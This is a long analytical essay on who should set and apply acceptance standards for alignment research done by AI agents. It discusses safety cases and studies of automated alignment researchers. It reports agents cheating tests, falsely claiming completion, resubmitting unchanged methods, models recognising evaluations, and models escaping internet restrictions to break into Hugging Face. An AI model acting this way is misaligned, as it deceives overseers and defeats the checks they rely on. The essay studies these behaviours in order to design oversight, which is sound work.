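# Who Should Set Acceptance Standards for AI-Generated Safety Research

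## What is an acceptance standard for AI-generated safety research?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), splits it into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment is whether a system tries to achieve the goal someone gives it. Value alignment is whether it keeps to a set of principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when it meets a situation unlike its training. Alignment researchers look for training methods that produce aligned systems, and for tests that reveal whether the methods worked. Safety research is a wider field, which Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes as including organisational processes and governance standards, with alignment as a core component.

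Until recently, people did this work. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a computel for running code, and act over many steps. An automated alignment researcher is an agent that proposes, runs and writes up alignment experiments with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude working on one alignment problem, each with a workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the other copies, and a server that scored its ideas. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI hopes that by March 2028 it will have a system that can set its own research questions.

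The attraction of AI-generated safety research is its speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about a feedback loop in which AI systems increasingly do the work of building better AI systems. If safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans at that point, they will probably run out of time.

Automating safety research need not remove people from it. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for cases where humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is sound, and he thinks even agents better than the top human experts could in principle work under human evaluation. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describe an early stage in which humans choose the targets and weigh the evidence, and a later one in which agents increasingly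 take over those tasks. Either way, agents will produce more research than anyone can read, and someone will have to decide repeatedly which results people may build on. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put the running cost of one agent at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Anthropic suggests that evaluating experiments, rather than thinking of them, could become the bottleneck.

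### An example: a method against deception

Suppose an AI agent in a developer's research division reports a training method that makes a model less deceptive. "Deceptive" here has the narrow meaning used by Chen and colleagues: under pressure, the model states something it privately knows to be false. When the agent tried the method on a small model, scores improved on several public deception benchmarks and on a held-out test, which the agent never saw while developing the method. The small model's performance in mathematics and general knowledge barely declined. The developer now wants to use the method on its next model, which is far larger.

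The case is invented, but it closely resembles a real study. Chen and colleagues had agents work on this same failure and nine others, using public benchmarks, a held-out test and a check on general ability.

The developer has reason to hesitate before going ahead. The method may have taught the small model to do well on deception tests and little else. It may also stop working at scale. When Anthropic's researchers tried their agents' best method on a production model, they found no statistically significant improvement. And human judgement is systematically wrong on some alignment questions, so a misleading result can convince every reviewer.

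The developer will also want to use the result to argue that the finished model is safe to release. In other dangerous industries, companies make that argument in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines one as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and aviation and other industries have since adopted it.

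Buhl and colleagues list four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the next model, the objective might be that it poses no unacceptable risk of deceiving users into serious harm. One argument might be that the developer trained deception out of it, and the agent's experiments would be part of the evidence. The scope would name the conditions under which the argument holds, such as access through a monitored service without release of the model's weights. Readers of a safety case assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Typically the developer writes the case, another party reviews it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator acts on it.

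### The parts of the standard

An acceptance standard is a stated rule for when people may rely on a research result in a decision, such as whether to train or release a model. It applies earlier than the safety case and covers one result rather than a whole system. A usable standard has five parts. The right-hand column below gives one possible version for the deception method, with wording and numbers made up for illustration.

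| Part | What it settles | Possible wording for the deception method |
|---|---|---|
| Claim covered | What exactly the researcher asserts | The method makes models lie less under pressure, including models as large as the next one |
| Evidence required | Which tests, run by whom, with which records | Public benchmarks, a held-out test, a rerun by a separate team, a log of every attempt |
| Threshold | How strong the evidence must be | At least half of the deceptive answers on the held-out test disappear, with no clear loss of general ability |
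| Use permitted | What people may do with an accepted result | Train the next model with the method, but do not cite it as grounds for release |
| Failure | What follows when a result falls short | One resubmission against a fresh held-out test, with the failed attempt kept on record |

The claim needs the most care, because researchers can cite one experiment for claims of very different strength. "The scores rose on this small model" is a modest claim that nearly anyone could check. "The method reduces deception" is much stronger. "The next model is safe to release, partly because we used this method" is stronger still, and the experiment alone is far from enough to support it.

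Navaie's proposed code for alignment research is based on this difference. It is the closest published model of an acceptance standard for such work, though it does not single out research by AI agents. Under the code, exploratory work needs little more than honest labels on its conjectures and a list of known uncertainties. A claim that a method reduces deceptive failure needs independent replication or adversarial verification (a determined attempt to break the result), plus a report on those attacks and an audit of the uncertainties. A claim used to justify deployment needs to meet all eight of the code's principles, unless publishing the details would be dangerous. So the developer in the example would have to meet stricter requirements once it moved the agent's result from the training plan into the safety case, even though nobody had run a new experiment.

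Requiring replication from AI agents would probably hold them to a stricter standard than the field has usually applied to humans. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. This was a small pilot coded by one person, and Navaie presents it as no more than indicative.

Evidence can concern a result or the process that produced it. Carlsmith draws this distinction and notes that most real evaluation mixes the two. Rerunning the deception experiment tests the output, while checking whether the agent could have reached the test data, or how it performs on problems with known answers, tests the process. One of Chen and colleagues' safeguards also checks the process. Each agent had to write a short paper on its method, which the system froze before any scores came in so that the agent could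 not invent a rationale afterwards.

Setting a threshold can be a technical matter, but whoever sets it also decides which side loses when the evidence is weak. Chen and colleagues rejected any method, whatever its safety score, if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a general-ability benchmark fell entirely below the original model's. Two people could apply that rule independently and agree. However, the rule rejects a method only when the damage is clear, and a small, noisy benchmark makes damage harder to detect. A safety case reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that a system is safe before it is accepted.

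There may be no defensible numerical standard for deception itself. Aircraft engineers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but Navaie argues that alignment lacks the failure statistics and stable conditions needed to make such a figure meaningful. His code instead grades each principle as absent, partial or met, and calls for stronger evidence as the possible harm grows. That seems reasonable, but it leaves more to the grader's judgment.

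Permission to use a result should probably come with conditions and an expiry. Navaie's code includes "reliance conditions and update triggers". For the deception method, this might mean that permission lapses if the developer changes how it trains its models or if someone publishes a successful attack.

The failure clause, which sets out what happens when a result fails, is easy to omit but important. If an agent can resubmit without limit, a useless method will eventually pass by luck, and Chen and colleagues caught agents resubmitting unchanged methods in the hope of a better score. The clause should also say whether training stops if a result fails when the developer is already halfway through training a model that relies on it. Otherwise, the decision falls to whoever is under the most pressure at the time.

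Even a good standard for single results is not enough, because somebody also has to judge the results together. Ten results might each pass and still add up to false confidence if they all share one mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "overall safety assessment" for the judgement, at the end of a research programme, of how probable it is that the next model is not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. A safety case is one form such an assessment can take.

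### Five roles inside "who decides?"

Deciding whether the developer may use the deception method involves at least five jobs, so the question of who should decide may have more than one answer.

Writing an acceptance standard and applying it are separate jobs, which different people may do. For the deception method, the writer chooses the kind of held-out test, sets the required reduction at half, and rules out citing the result as grounds for release. Ideally, the writer does this before the agent reports anything. An assessor then repeats the training with the agent's code, scores the resulting model, and records a pass or a fail. The assessor can do this well even if they think the threshold is a bad one.

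Approving the bodies that apply the standard is a separate job from assessing the research. If three outside laboratories offer to rerun experiments for developers, someone has to check that each has the skill, access and independence to do it, and be able to withdraw approval from any of them. The people who do this might never look at the deception result.

Someone must also decide what to do with an accepted result. A pass means that the developer may use the method, but its leadership might still find the method too expensive or prefer a rival one. A regulator with the necessary power might also forbid it for reasons unrelated to the test. If the standard isn't binding, leadership might use a method that failed.

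Last, somebody amends the standard. Suppose that by next spring agents have learned to write training data that closely resembles the held-out test. The test would then need replacing, and whoever has the authority to replace it may well have the authority to lower the threshold too.

One organization can write a standard while others certify that it has been met. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards for how companies manage themselves but does not issue certificates. External certification bodies do that, and a national accreditation body usually checks the certifiers, which ISO describes as adding another level of confidence. This example concerns management systems, so applying it to research results is an inference, but the separation of roles does not depend on the subject matter.

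At the other extreme, one organisation can do nearly everything. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks, and that it had slowed the scaling of its models to meet them. It also held back its largest planned training run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI set the standard, judged that it had not yet met it, and decided what to do as a result. It also revises its own rules, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a promise to update the document as the company's processes and legal obligations change. When a company's own staff apply its standard, there may be nobody whose job is to approve outside assessors.

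Most proposals fall in between. OpenAI's policy blueprint calls for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models and recommend mitigations, but "not to approve or block deployments", a line the blogger Zvi highlights in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. CAISI would apply a standard and leave the decision to others. Buhl and colleagues note that in some industries a regulator both reviews the safety case and makes the decision. Pachocki wants mandatory "safety bars" for continued AI development, which he would develop from the companies' existing policies. He suggests that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them, but he does not say who would write the final text.

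Four kinds of organisation are the main candidates for these jobs. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable models. They already write their own safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that they may revise these policies as they learn more. Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models or check developers' safety claims. Safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, are government bodies that study and test advanced AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI has proposed CAISI as the US government's leading evaluator of frontier models. Standards bodies, such as ISO and its European counterpart CEN-CENELEC, write technical standards by formal consensus. Licensed auditors could then check research against those standards, perhaps with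 practical assessments like those planned by the Appia Foundation, a new body announced in OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

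## Why is AI-generated alignment research hard to judge?

Which of these organisations should write the standard depends partly on how hard the research is to judge. If a careful outsider could get the answer by rerunning an agent's experiment, almost any competent body could write it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that much alignment research can't be checked this way, and that a research programme could convince everyone involved that a dangerous model is safe even if no one intends to mislead. They set aside the possibility that AI agents deliberately sabotage their work, which would make the research even harder to judge.

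### Tasks that are hard to supervise

Their argument starts from the alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear criteria of success, so experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it properly. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes that true. Tasks are hard to supervise when the criteria are unclear and human judgement is also systematically wrong.

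If reviewers made random mistakes, a developer could hire more of them and go with the majority. When their mistakes are systematic, a bigger panel adds confidence without correcting the error. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

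Alignment has many tasks of this kind because researchers cannot directly measure what they care about. A researcher improving a model's capabilities can train it, score it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model will behave badly when it has a real chance to do serious harm, but nobody can safely test this by giving it that chance. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activity, and experiments on models deliberately given a flaw. Someone then has to judge how much the proxy reveals about the model that matters. UK AISI, the institute where Bowkis and colleagues work, calls testing whether models will misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what they can do.

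Even work that looks crisp contains judgement calls. An agent that attacks a model to find its faults has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might provoke them, interpret what the model did and decide how to present it. In the deception example, counting false answers is crisp, but it takes judgement to decide which questions put the model under the right kind of pressure.

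### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish errors in individual results from errors in combining them. Even if every result is right within its stated uncertainty, the people who combine them can reach a false conclusion.

AI systems already often make errors in individual results. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues also cite convincing but false mathematical proofs. Many of these errors are fairly easy to catch now, but harder tasks are a concern.

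Human research is full of errors too, so the argument depends on AI errors being worse. The paper gives five reasons to think they are, of which optimisation pressure seems the strongest. Developers train agents partly on human approval. When a task is hard to supervise, approval is a less reliable sign of correctness, but training still rewards whatever reviewers accept. This removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Human researchers also want to please their reviewers, but nobody has optimised them for it nearly as heavily.

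Agents may also make mistakes that no human would make. In one of the paper's examples, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model taking it that it is a test. A reviewer might not think to check the filename. Models can sometimes detect who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could also recognize a test from details that no human would check.

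Agents that share weights, training data and training methods are likely to share blind spots, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people. Anthropic's nine copies of Claude are an early example of such agents. The volume of agents' work also makes it harder to judge. A safety assessment may rest on many more studies, with more hidden connections between them, and hurried reviewers catch fewer mistakes.

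Finally, methods for aligning superhuman systems might depend on arguments that humans cannot follow at all. This reason is more speculative than the others, and a standard for the next model probably does not need to solve the problem.

One objection is that people will know AI research is unreliable and discount it. A developer might give a thousand AI-written papers the weight of ten human ones and stay close to its original opinion. That would waste most of the work, but it would not create false confidence. The objection is fair against the more alarming versions of the argument. It is weaker against errors in combining results, because the right discount depends on what the papers have in common, so a uniform discount will often be wrong.

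### Ten passes and one shared flaw

The danger of a shared mistaken assumption is greatest when the studies look independent. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. They do not put numbers on it, but invented ones show how large the effect can be. Say that before any research there is a 20% chance that the model is misaligned. Ten studies test it. An aligned model passes each study with probability 0.9 and a misaligned model with probability 0.45, so a pass is twice as likely if the model is aligned. Each independent pass therefore halves the odds of misalignment. Those odds start at 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. After ten passes they are:

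1/4 × (1/2)^10 = 1/4 × 1/1024 ≈ 0.00024

That is a chance of about 0.02%, which most people would consider reassuring.

Now add a 10% chance that the studies share a flaw, and that the flaw lets a misaligned model pass each of them with probability 0.9 as well. If the flaw exists, ten passes carry no information, because both kinds of model do equally well. If it does not, the earlier calculation stands. The odds become:

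1/4 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1024) ≈ 0.025

The chance of misalignment is now about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times higher. Nothing about the individual studies has changed.

| Studies passed | Chance of misalignment if the studies are independent | Chance of misalignment with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

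In the right-hand column, the second ten studies barely lower the chance, which never falls below about 2.4% however many more the agents run. A single extra pass on an equally accurate study without the flaw would cut it from 2.5% to about 1.2%. A standard that only counts studies would reward running more with the same flaw, which is a particular problem when agents can produce them so easily.

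The calculation also shows a problem with numerical thresholds. Suppose the standard requires a chance of misalignment below 1%. An assessor who puts the probability of a shared flaw at 1% gets about 0.3% and accepts the model. Another assessor, who puts it at 10%, gets 2.5% and rejects the model on the same evidence. They cannot use the ten studies to determine which of them is right.

Nobody has a good estimate of how likely shared flaws are in practice, but there are some obvious candidates. One is the assumption, made in nearly every behavioural test, that the model acts in the test as it would outside it. In its own audits, Anthropic found signs in some runs that the model had recognised the situation as an evaluation. The researchers drew their main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not say it was being evaluated, but they accept that this is far from enough to rule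 out subtler forms of awareness. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model voiced such suspicions rose from 2% to over 20% during one part of its training.

They also report a case in which a set of evaluations failed together. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations detected no severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model known as "Hacker-Opus". But when researchers simulated a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hacker-Opus showed a strong tendency to join in. In the real attack, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's systems. One case cannot establish a rate, but it makes a 10% chance of a shared flaw seem less far-fetched. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is unsure whether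 current assessment techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year from now.

Engineers who write safety cases can partly address this problem with Bayesian belief networks, which map how the uncertainty in one piece of evidence depends on the uncertainty in others. These networks help with assumptions that somebody has already noticed, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that other assumptions will stay unknown, and that papers can be dependent as a group even when any two of them are independent. A developer could instead ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, which leaves less evidence to combine, but the assessment then relies on the agent's opinion of which papers matter.

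### Why trial and error may not correct the mistakes

Researchers in other sciences also make bad judgements, but later work usually exposes their mistakes. This happens reliably in physics and less so in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment the correction could come too late. An overoptimistic assessment might lead a developer to deploy a misaligned model, and people would discover the error only after the model had caused harm.

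In a note for colleagues at UK AISI, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin describes a trade-off between direct tests and safe ones. Giving a drug to patients is the most direct way to learn whether it works, but if it fails, the patients may die. Petri dish experiments are safe, but their results may not hold in people. Capabilities researchers can usually find a test between these extremes. A poor research idea eventually leads to a disappointing benchmark score, and the company tries another. Alignment researchers may have no middle option, because the only direct test of whether a method controls a superhuman system is to build the system and use it.

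This argument is much stronger for future models than for present ones. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. The Hacker-Opus case looks like successful trial and error, since a real break-in gave researchers the idea for a test that revealed something existing evaluations had missed. Learning the same lesson from a more capable model could do far more harm. A standard-setter can therefore allow some learning from failure, but only where the failure would be tolerable.

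### Judging the researcher instead of the research

Evidence about the process behind a piece of work matters most to people who cannot judge the work directly. In Carlsmith's example, a physicist can check the claims in a string theory textbook, while anyone else has to go by the authors' reputation and whether other experts reviewed the book. He also imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detail is evidence only because Bob probably could not have invented it, so the same alibi would prove much less if Bob were superintelligent.

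People often have good evidence that a colleague was trying to get the right answer, and such evidence is harder to get for AI systems. This is one reason to trust a paper by an AI agent less than an identical paper by a colleague. Researchers could look for such evidence by studying how an agent's behaviour carries over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they cannot. If they can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train the agent on level 1, test it on level 2, and treat the result as some evidence about level 3. They could also develop tools to identify what an agent is trying to do from its internal workings.

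Joshua Clymer builds a plan on this idea in *Training AI to do alignment research* (2025). Developers would grade agents on how they update their beliefs and whether they notice important uncertainties. To limit bias, they would use questions on which the graders have no strong views, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. They might also withhold everything from after 2020 and see whether the agents discover the key results themselves. Agents that did well would move on to work that nobody can grade. Clymer accepts that the plan fails if the agents are badly misaligned from the start. A commenter raised a different problem, arguing that critics who call AI research "slop" mean work that is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work. If those critics are right, graders may miss the flaws they should mark down.

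Bowkis and colleagues have a similar concern about any plan that trains agents on easier tasks. An agent might learn to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests very accurately. If those tests measure honesty badly, its accuracy is poor evidence that it can design a better test. If a task can't be graded, nobody can directly confirm that a skill has carried over to it.

An acceptance standard would probably use this kind of evidence as a qualification, requiring an agent to do well on problems with known answers before anyone relied on its research. This would be useful as long as the standard specified which kinds of task the qualification covered.

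### What experiments can settle

Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly hopeful, because he thinks a lot of alignment research is easier to judge than the hardest cases suggest. He sorts research by how it can be checked. In "number go up" work, a metric either improves or doesn't. In "normal science", like biology, people ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was useful or an interpretation fits the rest of the data, but new experiments keep narrowing the answers. He also puts mathematics in this group, because people are quite good at checking proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, people can only think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

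On this scheme, much of alignment research is normal science. Its experimenters have unusual advantages: they can examine both a model's behaviour and its internals, and can run experiments at the speed of a computer. If agents could do this work well, Carlsmith would have them do a great deal of it, including research on evaluation itself. Researchers could, for example, keep recent string theory results out of an agent's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the agent's help. A review method that worked in this test would deserve somewhat more trust on questions with no known answer.

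Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than it might seem. They differ mainly on whether interpreting an alignment experiment is like interpreting one in biology. Carlsmith points out that rival interpretations often imply further predictions that researchers can test. That seems right for claims about models that already exist and are safe to experiment on. It is less convincing for the claim that a method will keep working in a more capable model once people depend on it, because nobody can safely test that in advance. Carlsmith himself treats a safety case as partly conceptual, since someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk.

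### Choosing what to test

Running a test is easier to delegate than choosing one. A person can check an agent's run against the instructions to see whether it used the right model and counted the answers correctly. No such instructions exist for choosing the test. Whoever chooses it has to decide what counts as misalignment in a given setting, which failures matter most, and whether a failure comes from the model or the test. If they choose badly, agents can run the test correctly for months without learning anything useful.

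Agents have so far worked mainly on the easier part of alignment research, which is optimising against benchmarks they are given. In Chen and colleagues' division of labour, humans choose or build the benchmarks, so agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues class steering a research programme as hard to supervise, because it involves judging which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. They expect agents to invent their own metrics at some point. A hidden flaw in such a metric would affect all the research that optimises against it.

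People should therefore probably keep deciding which tests to use even after they stop running the tests themselves, though agents could still make suggestions. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast new alignment failures from those seen in earlier generations, and people could check its forecasts against what the next generation does.

### Which criteria can be numerical?

A standard-setter should sort results by how someone could find out that they were wrong. Outside researchers can repeat the experiment to check whether the deception method halved false answers on the held-out test. They can also check whether the method works on a particular larger model, if that model already exists. Numerical criteria suit such results, and many organisations could apply them. These criteria also suit formal proofs, although somebody still has to ask whether a proof's assumptions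 hold for a real model.

A standard can set minimum requirements for the claim that the model has become more honest, and has not just learned to do well on honesty tests. For example, it can require two tests of different design and a list of the assumptions that the studies share. But someone has to judge whether the two tests differ in the ways that matter. The final question is whether all the evidence together shows that the next model is safe enough, and even a numerical answer depends on someone's estimate of how likely a shared flaw is.

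For these results, the standard has to name a body and rely on its judgement. It can require the body to give written reasons, publish its estimate of the chance of a shared flaw and record any dissent, so that others can see how it reached its conclusion. Finding enough people with the expertise to serve is hard. They should also come from different research backgrounds, because reviewers with the same training may overlook the same flaw.

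## How do developers decide what to accept today?

Developers currently judge AI-generated alignment research mostly by rules they write themselves. The most detailed public example is the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, from Anthropic's fellows programme. They wanted to know whether agents could do this kind of research at all, and they did not offer their procedure as a standard for others. But they had to decide which of 1,601 machine-written methods counted as successes, and their rules cover most of what an acceptance standard needs. The main thing the rules leave out is what people may do with a method that passes.

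### How a method passes

The researchers chose ten well-studied alignment failures that a deployed model might plausibly show. For each failure, they picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve, then chose three to five benchmarks. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the task.

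Each benchmark also had to differ in some way from the others that test for the same failure. This requirement was weak for deception, since all three scored tests are parts of one benchmark, MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper, which the system froze before any scores came in. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, then read the code and rejected any method whose training data included benchmark material or came from the agent itself or a larger model. A second monitor compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run. Approval covered only that exact code,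 so an agent that edited it had to apply again.

An approved method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. A separate program scored the resulting model and returned only totals, which kept the test questions hidden from the agent. For each benchmark, the program worked out how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (trained score − original score) / (1 − original score)

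A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The program combined these shares with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. Suppose a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks. The ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is about 43%. If the method made no progress on the third benchmark, its overall score would be zero.

Demanding progress on several tests at once was justified. When Chen and colleagues scored one team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model is working on), the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The method did not carry over to two other prompt-injection benchmarks, where it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

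### What the capability check lets through

A method also had to pass the general-ability check described earlier, which compares the two models' confidence intervals. The researchers ran it on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 grade-school maths problems and 200 prompts whose instructions a program can check. With tests this small, a method fails only if a score drops by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points or more.

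All ten winning methods made their models worse at following instructions. For five, including the deception method, the loss was between 9.5 and 12 points, and all five passed the capability check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

Few readers would notice the choice of rule, but a different one could have reversed those decisions on the same data. Two confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant, so a direct test of the difference is stricter. If the two intervals are about equally wide, the direct test lowers the cut-off by a factor of √2, to about 8 or 9 points. By this rough calculation, all five methods would probably have failed. The agents might then have found gentler methods, so the result does not show that fixing deception has to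 lower scores this much.

Exactly where a limit is set matters even more when agents search hard for the highest score. Chen and colleagues also ran twelve agents for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, this time rejecting methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests. That limit contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. The best method that passed scored about 22 and was right at the limit, while the highest-scoring method overall scored 48 but exceeded it. Standard-setters should expect accepted methods to end up close to the limits they set.

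### The held-out test and the audit

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the original model on the held-out test. Some of these tests were more independent than others. The held-out test for deception was a separate benchmark with new scenarios. For power seeking, the researchers scored agents on text-adventure games from one collection and held out other games from the same collection.

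Each held-out test also had to probe the same mechanism as the scored tests. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so a pass for deception covers only lying under pressure.

The researchers used the held-out scores to choose one of the leading methods, so they needed another test that had played no part in the choice. They used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the target model's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The chosen methods improved on the original models for almost every failure, including when the researchers applied them to models up to 4.7 times larger.

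The audit results for deception were less favorable than the benchmark results. The winning method closed 82% of the gap on the scored tests but lowered the audit score only from 7.5 to about 5.7. In the audit, a mid-ranked method did just as well, and one near the bottom made the model significantly worse despite a positive benchmark score. The two measures agreed much better for prompt injection, where the audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they draw no firm conclusion about the pattern.

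The audit has no pass mark, so a developer who wanted to use the deception method would have to decide whether 5.7 is good enough. That probably depends on what the model will do once people use it.

### What the agents achieved

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a version of the same study with a broader title, reports the winning score for each failure.

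| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed on the scored benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick | 67% |
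| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's belief instead of holding to the truth | 26% |

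These scores are somewhat too high because each comes from the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and random noise gave their scores a standard deviation of 5 points, the top method would score about 13 points too high. The audit avoids this problem because nobody used it to choose the top method.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the agents constantly saw their scores and tried again, which the humans could not do. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at frontier developers might have done better. The result is decent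 evidence that agents can produce useful candidates quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether they would beat a human team with the same feedback.

In the case closest to a real use of such research, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the agent was optimising against a Petri audit, so the audit could no longer serve as a held-out final test. The researchers also did not check whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on these methods in a production model.

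### Two titles for one study

The version with the narrower title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures and drops the word "reliably". The main figures are the same in both versions, and both abstracts conclude only that automating research on such failures may soon be practical. The researchers therefore appear to have changed the wording without withdrawing a finding. Neither version gives a reason for the change.

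In a blog post under the broader title, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In the narrower version, they say the decision rests on benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance, rather than on open-ended human judgement. This is more accurate, because language models grade some of the benchmarks and fallible humans chose all of them. The narrower title also better matches what the tests support. Someone who read only the broader title might think that agents could already deal with failures that nobody knows how to measure.

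### Who did each job

| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the failures, benchmarks and limits | Chen and colleagues |
| Proposing and running methods | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Approving the code before training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Scoring the trained models | An automatic evaluator, with a language model grading some answers |
| Running and judging the final audit | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Looking for cheating afterwards | Claude Sonnet 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 reviewing the flagged runs |

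People outside the project had some influence. Academics and other researchers wrote many of the public benchmarks, so the team largely chose among other people's tests. Chen and colleagues also published their code and benchmarks, so outsiders can rerun the work. But the 28 recruited researchers were competitors rather than judges, and the study describes no outside body that approved the monitors or could have overruled the team.

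Using the same model as researcher and monitor is an obvious weakness, because both will probably miss the same problems. The monitor only has to compare code with a short list of rules, which doesn't require good scientific judgement. Still, having a different company's model or a human read a random sample of the code would take little effort and add a safeguard.

The later search found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs, or 2.4%, and the researchers excluded them. None of the methods they reported came from a flagged run. The figure is probably a minimum, since it counts only the cheating that models from the same family could recognise. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Someone could estimate how much the search misses by planting known violations and counting how many it finds.

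### An earlier procedure and its loopholes

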